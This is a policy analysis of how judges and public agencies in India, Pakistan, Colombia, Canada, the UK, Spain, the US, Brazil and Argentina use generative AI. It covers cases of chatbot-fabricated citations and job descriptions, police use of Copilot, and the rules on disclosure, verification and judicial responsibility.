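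The audit in the eighth guideline would show that a judge had consulted AI, but without the question and the reply, an appeal court could not tell how the judge had used the answer. The ten guidelines also do not expressly require a judge to tell the parties. Colombia, by contrast, puts the explanation in the ruling, where the parties can contest it, and lets judges use general chatbots if they accept the burdens that come with them.

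Verification also takes time that Indian district judges may not have. *Phantom Precedents*, a post on the student-edited law blog Law and Other Things, cites a study of more than 1,700 district courts in which the median workload was 4,270 cases per judge per year. By the post's estimate, that leaves 14 to 17 minutes per case. Looking up one citation takes a minute or two, but confirming that a long judgment supports the point it is cited for may take the rest of that time.

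Other Indian courts have followed Kerala, though unevenly. In November 2025, the Supreme Court's research centre published a white paper that tells judges and staff to independently verify AI-generated summaries and lists of precedents. It also promotes Indian-built tools such as LegRAA, a research assistant that draws on Supreme Court judgments. *Phantom Precedents* describes the white paper as closer to advice than to enforceable rules. The Gujarat High Court became the second High Court with its own AI policy, according to TaxGuru, an Indian tax and law site. The policy covers permitted and prohibited uses, verification, personal accountability and the consequences of violations.

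India has no dedicated legislation on AI in courts, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India* notes, so the rules a judge must follow depend on the state. In early 2026 the Supreme Court took up a trial court order that relied on four fabricated judgments, and said that relying on such material was misconduct.

### Pakistan's Supreme Court on AI in judging

Pakistani judges began consulting chatbots at about the same time. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026) reports that lower courts have informally used tools such as ChatGPT for legal research, and cites a 2023 injunction and juvenile bail matter in Punjab as an example.

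Pakistan's Supreme Court considered judges' use of AI in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, Petition 1010-L of 2022, a rent dispute in which a landlord had spent more than seven years trying to recover his property. The court ordered the tenant to leave. That result did not depend on AI, which the judges discussed because of the delay. Pakistan had 2.22 million pending cases as of 2024, according to a note on the decision by Jamali, a civil judge, also titled *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*.

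Justices Syed Mansoor Ali Shah and Aqeel Ahmed Abbasi heard the case on March 13, 2025, and the court issued Shah's 18-page judgment the following month. In it, Shah urged "careful optimism", according to CW Pakistan's *Supreme Court Urges Cautious Use of AI in Pakistan’s Judicial System* (2025). He wrote that ChatGPT and DeepSeek can make judges more productive but cannot replace human reasoning, discretion and empathy. He also warned of bias in AI tools for bail and sentencing.

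In the judgment, Shah asked the National Judicial (Policy Making) Committee and the Law and Justice Commission to write guidelines together on the practical limits of AI use, according to The News' *Supreme Court issues landmark ruling on AI regulation in legal system*. In a later case from 2025, *Abdul Salam Khan v. Bank Al-Habib*, the Supreme Court went further in AI's favour and described efficient case management with AI tools as a constitutional responsibility.

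The *Ishfaq Ahmed* judgment encourages broader uses of AI than the word "aid" might suggest. They include organising large volumes of evidence and identifying the central legal questions in a long case file, according to a policy brief by IPRI (2025), a research institute in Islamabad. Both happen before the judge decides the case, so if the software leaves out the decisive question, the judge may answer the wrong one, even with careful reasoning that is entirely their own.

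### Whether the replies influenced the judges

The three rulings largely support the view that open consultation does no harm because everyone can see it. Each has enough law and fact to support its result without the ChatGPT passages. Disclosure also made the Colombian review possible. If the judge had written only that Law 1753 exempts autistic children, the mistake would have looked like any other legal error, and court staff would have had no questions to run again. In England, Lord Justice Birss reportedly put a ChatGPT summary of an area of law into a judgment and acknowledged it only later, at a conference, so readers of the judgment had no reason to examine that paragraph differently from the rest.

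The opposing view is that a chatbot can shape a ruling by framing the issue, even when the judge discloses using it. Some of the framing came from the judges. The Cartagena judge asked whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases, but not whether it had ever ruled the other way. Chitkara assumed the cruelty in his question, although Singh had not yet been convicted. Such questions tend to produce answers that support the view behind them.

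Disclosure also does little to establish when the judge made up his mind. A judge can consult a chatbot first and still put its text after his reasoning. The text appears in that sequence in both rulings, and the Colombian court gave the sequence considerable weight. Chitkara finished hearing the bail application on February 21 and issued the order on March 27, but the order doesn't indicate when he consulted ChatGPT. A dated copy of the exchange would be better evidence than the layout of a judgment, but neither Colombia's twelve criteria nor Kerala's guidelines expressly require judges to save one.

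Chitkara's account does not rule out some influence from ChatGPT. He told The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom* that he did not rely on it to decide the case. However, he had wondered whether he was leaning too heavily on his "consistent view" that unusual cruelty should count against bail, and asked for a summary of the case law. A reassuring reply could have settled that doubt without changing the outcome or the wording of the order.

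On balance, the harmless reading fits these three results better, most clearly in Manipur, where ChatGPT did not find what the judge needed. That reading can't be extended to consultation in general, because a judge has less reason to print the exchange when a chatbot's answer contradicted his view, and the Colombian court pointed out that such use had become known only when judges declared it.

All three judges also asked narrow questions and received a few paragraphs of general text, far short of a reasoned draft. The Colombian test works fairly well in these cases because the decisions include the judge's own analysis, which readers can compare with the generated text. The test would be much harder to apply to a judge who followed the Pakistani court's suggestion and began by having software identify the questions to decide.

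## AI-drafted findings in immigration and other agency decisions

In late February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist, in a letter that described her job entirely wrongly. The letter disclosed that generative AI had helped to process her application but did not include the AI's output, whereas the Cartagena judge had printed ChatGPT's replies.

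### The refusal of Kémy Adé

Adé, who is French, has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from Sorbonne University. She was working as a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. About a year after she applied, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) told her that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed.

The refusal letter listed Adé's duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. *When AI gets it wrong*, by the Canadian lawyer Powell (2026), recounts that Adé had never done this work or claimed to. Canada gives each occupation a code with a list of typical duties. According to the immigration advice site Moving2Canada, the code in the refusal was not the one Adé had applied under.

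A disclaimer at the bottom of the letter mentioned the AI. The Toronto Star, which broke the story on March 24, believed that IRCC had never before explicitly acknowledged generative AI in a refusal. The newspaper's account, as quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, by haroldbasset, a post on the technology site Slashdot, attributes three statements to the letter:

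- IRCC had used generative AI to support the processing of the application.
- "[A]ll generated content was verified by an officer."
- Generative AI "was not used to make or recommend a decision".

This is the Star's wording, and the letter's own may differ slightly.

Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said, "I cannot comprehend how any human being could make this decision," according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline gets her nationality wrong. Vukelic wanted to see what the officer had seen. IRCC answered that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it. Vukelic asked for reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file. The press accounts from March and April report no new decision.

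IRCC's answer could be literally true. An officer deciding this kind of application works out what the applicant's job involves, compares it with the occupation claimed, and refuses if they don't match. Someone who builds robot panels does not have the work experience of a biomedical researcher. If software supplied the job description and the officer did the rest, the officer may have reasoned correctly from a false description.

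The claim that an officer verified the content is much harder to accept, because comparing the generated description with the application would have exposed the error in seconds. Perhaps nobody compared them, or perhaps the officer checked the description against the wrong document, such as the standard list of duties for the wrong occupation code.

That code also leaves some doubt about what the software did. Vukelic believes it hallucinated the job description, but if someone had entered the wrong code, the software could have accurately reproduced the duties that go with it. The published accounts do not identify the tool or include its output, so neither explanation can be confirmed. Without the disclaimer, most readers would probably have assumed IRCC had mixed up two files.

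### What IRCC allowed its officers to do

Two weeks before the refusal, IRCC prepared a briefing for its minister to use in Parliament. The briefing, *Question Period Note* (2026), states that the department does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications". This ban is broader than the one in IRCC's November 2024 answer to Parliament, which ruled out only external tools (openparliament.ca, 2024).

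The same briefing lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use. It also describes IRCC Assistant (Beta), an internal chatbot that the department launched in early 2026 to help employees with writing, editing, summarising and analysis.

IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month, explains how the department reconciles these positions by sorting AI uses into tiers. The "everyday" tier covers low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process", including creating summaries and producing documents. Assessments and recommendations fall into a medium-risk tier, where no tool may refuse an application or recommend refusal.

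Adé's refusal is a good reason to doubt that a summary belongs in the bottom tier. IRCC refused her because of what it believed her job was, so the person or system that described the job determined the result.

The department is more careful with tools that flag risk. Its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool looks for patterns in past fraud cases, which staff use to select new applications for further checks. The tool's output is close to a risk score, and the officers deciding those applications do not see it directly. IRCC says that a two-step process guards against an officer refusing someone simply because a system flagged the file, which would be a form of automation bias. The briefing describes no similar barrier for generated summaries, and one would hardly be possible because the summaries are meant to be read.

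The strategy instead commits staff to rigorously validating AI-generated information against reliable sources, which is roughly what the disclaimer Adé received said had happened.

Since the case became public, IRCC has maintained that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, as it told New Canadian Media for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. In July 2026, it also confirmed to the outlet, for *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle*, that it uses AI and advanced analytics for "generating officer summaries". Both statements can be true only if reading a summary of the file is not part of deciding the application.

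### Police advice on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

In England, AI-generated claims contributed to a ban on away supporters at a football match. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. Birmingham City Council, which was responsible for the match's safety certificate, took advice from a Safety Advisory Group that included local agencies and councillors. On October 16 the group decided that Maccabi's supporters could not attend.

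West Midlands Police had driven that decision, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Home Affairs Committee. The force's main argument was the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Some of its key claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

On October 8, the officer commanding the operation recommended that the group review whether away supporters should attend. The group's chair asked the next day for a "slightly more clear rationale". The commander replied on October 10 that 2,000 Dutch police had been deployed, that people had been thrown into the river, and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The committee found that an AI search had produced some of the questionable information in this letter, but did not specify which claims. The group imposed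 the ban on October 16.

The government then pressed for other options, and the group met again on October 24. For that meeting the police submitted a longer paper with more false claims, some of them AI-generated. It included a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. This is the most obvious hallucination in the case, but it came too late to affect the original ban, whereas the letter of October 10 came in time to do so.

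Copilot does not fully explain the outcome. The force already wanted the supporters kept away, and Copilot seems to have supplied support for that conclusion. The force also gave great weight to a conversation with Dutch police on October 1, and it played down sound intelligence that some people in Birmingham were talking of arming themselves before the match. The chief inspector of constabulary attributed the force's errors to confirmation bias, and the committee agreed.

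This result is discouraging for the duty to give reasons, because asking for reasons is a weaker check when they take so little effort to produce. The chair asked the police to justify themselves, as a careful decision-maker should. The police supplied a justification within a day, partly from a chatbot, and nobody on the panel tested it properly, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

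The force took three months to admit what had happened. On December 1 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", not from AI. On January 6 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee found that officers had used Copilot without authorisation and had not at first told Guildford. Harris (2026) reported for Sky News, in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, that the affair forced him out. The police watchdog is investigating the conduct of the officers involved.

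### A child-protection report and a phantom quotation

An Australian case shows how AI text can mislead without inventing anything. In September 2024 Victoria's information commissioner reported on a child-protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The court had to consider the safety of a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but the report listed it among the child's age-appropriate toys, as evidence that the parents were supporting the child's development.

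The commissioner concluded that the errors had not changed the outcome for the child, but they made the risk look smaller than it was. Because the doll existed, a search for invented facts would not have caught the mistake. A reader would have needed to know why the doll was in the file.

A more recent Canadian decision probably should not count as a third example, though it looks like one. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, part of the country's refugee tribunal, took away the refugee status of a Hungarian man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The government had learned that Hungary had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said he had not known about the charge and that the police force he used to work for had invented it in retaliation.

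People who committed a serious non-political crime before they arrived are not eligible for refugee status, so the case depended largely on whether harassment is serious enough. The tribunal quoted the Federal Court as saying that "Canadian Courts have consistently held that criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime." It named no case, and the Federal Court has never said this. On November 3, 2026, in *Horvath v. Canada*, Justice Angus Grant called the source a "phantom" decision and sent the matter back (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*).

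Nobody raised AI in the case, although an invented quotation from a court looks like a chatbot's work. Peter Ivanyi, the man's own lawyer, does not believe the tribunal used AI. He thinks the adjudicator was careless and misread some of the large volume of case law the government supplied. The tribunal says it directs its members not to use AI in their decisions.

Grant did not need to know where the sentence came from. The judge said that forgetting to cite a real authority would have been inconsequential, and that an accurate paraphrase without a citation would not have been a particular concern. The quotation mattered because it was false and answered the central question.

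### How Canadian courts review ready-made reasons

Adé could have gone to the Federal Court if IRCC had refused to reopen her file. The court reviews whether a decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, but it does not decide the immigration application afresh. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada ruling, a reasonable decision requires reasons that are intelligible, transparent and sufficient to justify the result.

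The court has applied these tests to reasons that officers prepare in bulk with a tool called Chinook. IRCC built Chinook on Microsoft Excel to make information from its case system easier for officers to work through, and it also helps them prepare their notes. In *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes*, Zyfi (2023) counted 32 offices abroad and a processing centre in Ottawa that used it. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations.

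Applicants who challenged the tool itself have lost. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two such rulings from 2023. In *Haghshenas*, a man argued that AI had helped IRCC decide to refuse him a work permit. The court found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja*, the applicant argued that Chinook let officers extract data and generate notes too quickly for a fair assessment. The court wanted evidence that the tool had caused the officer to overlook something important, and the applicant had none.

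Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian*, a study permit case, the officer's notes consisted largely of stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond held that stock phrases are not automatically improper, but that the court must be able to see that the officer considered the facts and why the officer reached the conclusion. He set aside the refusal because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, he also set aside a refusal that barely responded to the applicant's detailed study plan. He warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the file, but he did not find that Chinook had caused the omission.

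*Mehrara* (2024) followed the same pattern. Justice Battista set aside a refusal because the officer had doubted a student's career plan without addressing the evidence for it. The judge did not find that Chinook had made the process unfair or caused the error.

The court compares the reasons with the file and gives little weight to how the officer produced them. This approach would have helped Adé, because the reasons she was given contradicted her documents. Applicants also do not have to prove that an official used AI, which they can rarely do.

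The approach is weaker when a language model writes the reasons. Cassandra Fultz, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals stating only that the purpose of a trip "is not consistent with a temporary stay", with no reference to the evidence. A court can tell from such a generic sentence that the officer may not have thought about the case. But a language model can draft reasons that mention the applicant's degree, employer and savings, and explain why each falls short. If the details are right, the court will probably conclude that the officer engaged with the evidence, even if the officer never opened the file.

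Time pressure makes this worse. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer, points to internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each application for temporary residence. Two minutes is enough to read a summary but not to check one against bank statements and reference letters. (Adé's application was for permanent residence, so the figure may not describe her case.)

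Keeping records of what the officer saw would help. In *Mehrara* the applicants complained that they knew little about Chinook's role. Justice Battista accepted that the court could decide their case without the material the tool had generated, but cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be the best practice, especially when it includes risk indicators. The argument for keeping it is at least as strong for a chatbot, where the record would consist of the instruction, the documents supplied and the reply. IRCC now sends applicants the officer's decision notes with a refusal (IRCC, *Explaining application refusals*, 2025). An applicant can check the officer's stated reasons in those notes for errors of fact, but the notes do not necessarily include the summary that the officer read first.

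### Guidance for civil servants

Governments have written a lot of guidance on AI for their staff, separate from the courts' rules for judges. Most of it covers either everyday chatbot use or automated decision systems, and an official's signing of an AI-generated draft involves some of both.

The Government of Canada's (2024) guide on the use of generative AI tells institutions to evaluate tools for their potential to help employees, not replace them. Its tip sheet, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, warns against processing client cases on a public tool. That warning protects personal information but does not address errors made by a secure internal chatbot.

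The second document, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, binds departments. Before a system goes into production, the department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment (a standard evaluation of the system's risks) and publish the results. It must also notify people before the decision. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to read both the guide and the directive before adopting AI.

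The Government Digital Service published the UK government's AI Playbook in February 2025 as guidance rather than law. One of its ten principles is that officials should have meaningful human control at the right stages, and it advises against leaving significant decisions to generative AI alone. Under this guidance, a civil servant can draft a decision with AI and then review it. How much review counts as meaningful depends largely on the department. West Midlands Police would have failed almost any standard, since officers passed on Copilot's claims without basic checks.

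Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, sets the main rules for how US federal agencies use AI. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train and assign people to oversee them, and give those affected a way to appeal.

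### Whether a signature takes a decision outside the rules

IRCC's defence in the Adé case was that a human made the decision. If rules on automated decisions covered only decisions made without a human, that would be a complete defence, and any agency could avoid the rules by having an official sign whatever the system produced.

Canada's directive is broader than that, because it applies to systems that replace or assist an official's judgment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives as one example a system that generates "an assessment, recommendation, score, summary or other information" and presents it to the officer during the decision-making process. On this reading, the directive covers a system that summarizes an applicant's job, even if an officer reads the summary carefully and signs the letter personally.

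The disclaimer in Adé's letter therefore did not settle whether the directive applied. According to the disclaimer, AI had not made or recommended the decision, but the test under the directive is whether AI assisted. If the directive did apply, a note at the foot of the refusal also came too late, because the directive requires notice before the decision.

The Government of Canada (2024) lists five conditions that a system must meet, and IRCC could dispute whether its tool meets two of them. The department must use the system within an administrative decision-making process and in a production environment. IRCC could argue that an office chatbot is a general writing aid, like a word processor, and that a tool still labelled "Beta" is not in production. The first argument has some force if the chatbot tidies an officer's grammar, but very little if it supplies the facts behind a refusal.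 The second would be odd if staff were using the tool on real applications.

In practice, the department is the first to classify its own tools. IRCC says that it carries out impact assessments for all automated systems that support officers' decisions, whether or not they use AI. Yet in its briefing, IRCC calls IRCC Assistant a productivity tool and mentions no assessment for it. The strategy's "everyday" tier has the same effect, since a department that regards summaries as separate from decision-making has no reason to apply the directive to them.

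Under the American memorandum, a system can also count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid that classification simply by adding human oversight. The phrase "principal basis" is a weakness, because an agency could say that a generated draft was only one of several things the official considered, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated only if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. A decision should therefore count as solely automated if an official merely rubber-stamped an AI draft, but someone has to show that this happened. That is harder when the AI drafts reasons than when it only produces a score, because the decision then includes written reasons whether or not the official was meaningfully involved.

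It is hard for applicants to supply the proof. Yameena Ansari, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records her clients can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting was used in their case. Adé knew about the AI only because IRCC told her, and she could show that the text was wrong only because it described someone else's job.

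## Court rules on drafting judgments with AI

Spain, England and Wales, the US federal courts, Brazil and the Argentine province of Chubut have all given their judges rules or guidance on generative AI, but none generally requires judges to tell the parties when they use it. Someone who loses a lawsuit may therefore never get a notice about AI like the one in Kémy Adé's refusal letter.

All five leave the decision to the judge, as the Colombian, Indian and Pakistani rules do. They differ on how much of the written judgment AI may supply, and most do not specify whether the judge must decide the case before asking for a draft.

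### Five texts compared

Spain has the most detailed rules on drafts. The council that governs its judges, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, issued *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which took effect on January 30, 2026. According to its preamble, Spanish authorities were already developing several tools to draft judgments, including one for the commercial courts.

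In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises judges and their staff. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, 2026, adds expectations for adopting and overseeing AI tools.

The American guidance is the hardest to assess because the judiciary has not published the text. A task force sent it to all federal judges and their staff on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Judge Wingate's faulty restraining order. Outsiders know it mainly from a letter to Senator Grassley, in which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts summarised it as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance is interim. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a Reuters story from September,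 reports that the task force expects to present further recommendations within a year. Meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. In April, Chubut's highest court approved the Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) as Agreement 5435/2025.

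| | May AI draft reasons? | Which tools may judges use? | Must the judge decide first? | Must anyone disclose or log the use? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spain** | Yes, if the judge asks for the draft and reviews it fully | Tools from the justice authorities or the council; others only for study, with public material | Not stated | No duty to tell the parties; tools must keep operations traceable | Possible liability under the law on the judiciary, and corrective measures |
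| **England and Wales** | No express ban, but the guidance advises against AI legal analysis | Approved tools only | Not stated | No general duty to disclose | The guidance sets no penalty |
| **US federal courts** (from the official summary) | Not stated; judges should not delegate decisions | Courts may approve tools locally and define their tasks | Not stated | Judges should consider disclosure | None stated; users are accountable |
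| **Brazil** | Yes, as supporting text that the judge directs and finalises | Preferably the court's own; private ones on conditions if the court has none | In effect, for drafting that counts as low-risk | Automatic internal log; mention in the ruling is optional | Courts must correct, suspend or withdraw a non-compliant tool; the judge stays responsible |
| **Chubut** | Yes, but not decide | No list; secure platforms | Not stated | No | Nothing stated |

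### How much of a judgment AI may draft

A Spanish instruction allows AI to draft a whole ruling, but only if the judge wants a draft, is free to change every word, and gives it a "personal, complete and critical" review. The instruction still forbids judges to delegate the assessment of facts and evidence or the interpretation of the law.

Those two rules are hard to reconcile. A full draft in a contract dispute has to state which witness was right and what the disputed clause means, so software that writes one proposes answers to questions it may not decide. The instruction relies on the judge's review to make those answers the judge's own. It also provides that AI drafts never count as automated decisions, no matter how quickly the judge signs them.

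Another Spanish rule bans the use of AI output that "directly or indirectly" affects a judge's independence. The aim is reasonable, but the rule is hard to follow deliberately, because a judge who has accepted a draft through automation bias will usually believe the draft was right.

The English guidance lists summarising long texts as potentially useful, with care, but does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis. Its reason on analysis is that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning", which becomes a weaker reason as the models improve. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, the 2026 position statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. That prohibition would apply however good the model was. Neither rule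 clearly covers a judge who has worked out the reasons and asks an approved tool to write them up.

The advice against using AI for legal research may not last either. In June 2026, the UK government announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges that would include legal research, Scottish Legal News reported.

Chubut's directives allow AI to help with "ideas or drafts" and require trained professionals to review all output before it enters a case. They don't require the reviewer to be the judge, so a court could meet this requirement by having a clerk check a draft that the judge then signs without examining it.

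American judges get less direction. The Administrative Office says judges should not delegate core functions, such as decision-making and adjudicating cases, and recommends "extreme caution" when AI helps with novel legal questions. It leaves each judge to decide whether writing the reasons is also a core function.

### Deciding before drafting

Brazil comes closest to requiring the judge to decide first. Its resolution treats AI-written supporting text for a ruling as low-risk if the judge supervises and finalises it and gives the instructions, particularly on preliminary issues and the merits. A judge can hardly give instructions on the merits without having formed a view of them. The resolution treats software that itself reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts as high-risk and subjects it to closer auditing.

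A Spanish judge could ask AI for a complete draft judgment before reading the file and still comply with the rules by reviewing the draft thoroughly afterwards. English judges must read the underlying documents, but the guidance does not stop them from reading an AI summary first.

For at least one task, anonymising judgments, English judges follow the safer order of writing first and using AI afterwards. In New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, explains that the judge writes the judgment in the normal way and the software then suggests edits, which the judge can accept or ignore. The software cannot influence the outcome because the judge has already written it down.

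A rule about sequence would be hard to enforce without a record. Brazil's resolution requires the court's internal system to automatically log any use of generative AI to help write a ruling, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Spain's instruction also requires traceability, but the clause is among the rules on personal data, so its main purpose is probably to catch leaks and misuse. The instruction does not give the parties a right to see the records.

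In England, judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. This treats a chatbot's work much like a clerk's memos, which have never been shared with the parties.

Witnesses may soon face a stricter rule than judges. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). One argument for the difference is that the other side has to test a witness's evidence and needs to know whose words it is testing, whereas a judge publishes reasons that an appeal court can review. But this assumes that the published reasons are the judge's own, and disclosure would help to establish whether they are.

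Limits on tools are easier to enforce, since a court can decide what to install. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that approved tools in England and Wales must keep their data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have web access switched off. These requirements mostly protect confidentiality. They may do little for accuracy, because a model without web access or a legal database must answer questions about case law from its training or from documents the judge supplies.

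### The EU AI Act

In Spain, the EU's 2024 AI Act also regulates the tools themselves. Its heaviest obligations apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include, as the Spanish preamble notes, systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular set of facts. Software that drafts a judgment from the case file fits that description well.

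Software that anonymises rulings or handles scheduling is not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because that category excludes purely ancillary administrative work. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a tool for summarising case files. Canada's immigration department similarly treats summaries as separate from decision-making.

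The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce risks, document how the system works, build in automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it must be able to disregard its output and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. A court that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and inform individuals when it helps to make a decision about them. This duty to inform would give many parties in Spain notice they do not get under the council's instruction.

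None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for this class of system, but changes that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed in May 2026 moved it to December 2, 2027.

Judges may also supervise the tools they use. A Spanish bill would make the judicial council's data-protection directorate responsible for enforcing the Act for AI in the courts. The council asked for this role to protect judicial independence, but it would then both supply some of the tools and police them.

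### A tax judge's use of Copilot

In August 2025 a British tribunal judge disclosed using AI to draft a ruling, although no rule required the disclosure. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first published one of its kind in the UK.

The case, the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), involved eleven appeals over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to hand over five categories of documents, which they hoped would help show that they had claimed tax relief in time or that HMRC could no longer deny it. HMRC replied that it had already searched for some of the documents and that the other requests were too broad, were unnecessary or covered confidential material.

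Judge Christopher McNall decided the application without a hearing and granted part of it. HMRC had to search again for tax returns and related forms and disclose a narrower set of letters than the taxpayers wanted. It did not have to disclose its internal documents or its exchanges with foreign tax authorities.

At the end McNall added eight paragraphs headed "The use of AI". They describe the division of work as follows:

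- He used Copilot Chat, a Microsoft assistant that judges can reach through their own secure platform, principally to summarise the documents.
- He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate.
- He did not use AI for legal research.
- He weighed the arguments and framed the terms of the order himself.

McNall also said the application suited the method because it was a discrete question of case management, was argued entirely in writing, and did not require him to judge anyone's honesty. He cited a 2024 practice direction under which tribunals are to make full use of tools that speed up decisions. He acknowledged that judges do not usually have to describe their preparatory work, but thought it appropriate here.

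The arrangement has a safeguard. The parties set out their main arguments in five written submissions, so each side could have noticed at once if the decision had misstated one of its arguments.

That safeguard is weaker against omissions, such as a point Copilot might have dropped from a long submission. McNall doesn't describe how he checked the summaries or mark which passages began as AI text, and he doesn't attach the instructions he typed.

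The reasoning shows signs of independent thought. McNall noted that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, and he considered possible reasons why HMRC had apparently left out some of its own correspondence. He then chose a middle course that neither side had proposed. But outsiders have no draft to compare with the decision, as the courts in *Anderson* and *Cojocaru* did, and a capable model could also write a balanced compromise. His account is plausible mainly because it is specific and he was not obliged to give it.

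McNall applied to his own decision a test from the Upper Tribunal, the next court up, which requires that a fair reading of the decision make clear that the judge brought independent judgment to the issues. A reader can apply this test only to the text of the decision.

### What "the judge remains responsible" leaves unchecked

"This decision has my name at the end," McNall wrote. "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material." Almost every set of rules for judges contains some version of this principle. In England and Wales, judges are "personally responsible" for material produced in their name. Spain gives them "full and exclusive" responsibility, and Chubut's directives place ultimate responsibility on the people who use the tool. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), which sets out guidelines by five American judges and a professor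 for their colleagues, takes the same position.

Under the formula, a judge who issues a bad ruling can't blame a software company, a ministry that supplied the tool, or an intern who used ChatGPT without permission. The formula also protects judicial independence, because nobody else gains a say in the decision by sharing responsibility for it. Judges already had the same responsibility for orders that lawyers drafted.

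Holding judges responsible for their rulings does not ensure that they check the drafts. If two judges receive the same AI-written ruling, and one spends three hours comparing it with the file while the other reads only the last page and signs, both are equally responsible. Unless the draft contains a visible error, the careless judge will probably never be held to account. Neals and Wingate were also responsible for their orders, but lawyers found the mistakes.

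The formula also assumes that the judge has time to verify the output. Courts usually adopt drafting tools to save time, and checking reduces the saving. If managers then expect judges to finish more cases, each judge remains fully responsible for the decisions but has less time to check them. According to Rose, the English pilots at least examined how much human checking the tools need. The position statement requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work, but that wording could cover anything from a quick skim to an afternoon's work.

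A rule that set a minimum reading time would be more exact but easy to evade, and a court administrator who monitored how judges think could threaten their independence. Spot checks seem more promising. A court could compare a sample of AI drafts with the signed rulings and the files to see whether judges had corrected the errors. Brazil's log could help a court find such a sample. Spain's council must audit the tools that government authorities supply, and England's steering group assesses tools before judges use them, but a judge can still use a sound tool carelessly.

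### What judges should do and what they do

Since January 30, 2026, a Spanish judge who pastes a case file into a public chatbot can't plausibly claim that the rules were unclear. The American guidance is weaker evidence of what a court system expects because the public has only a summary.

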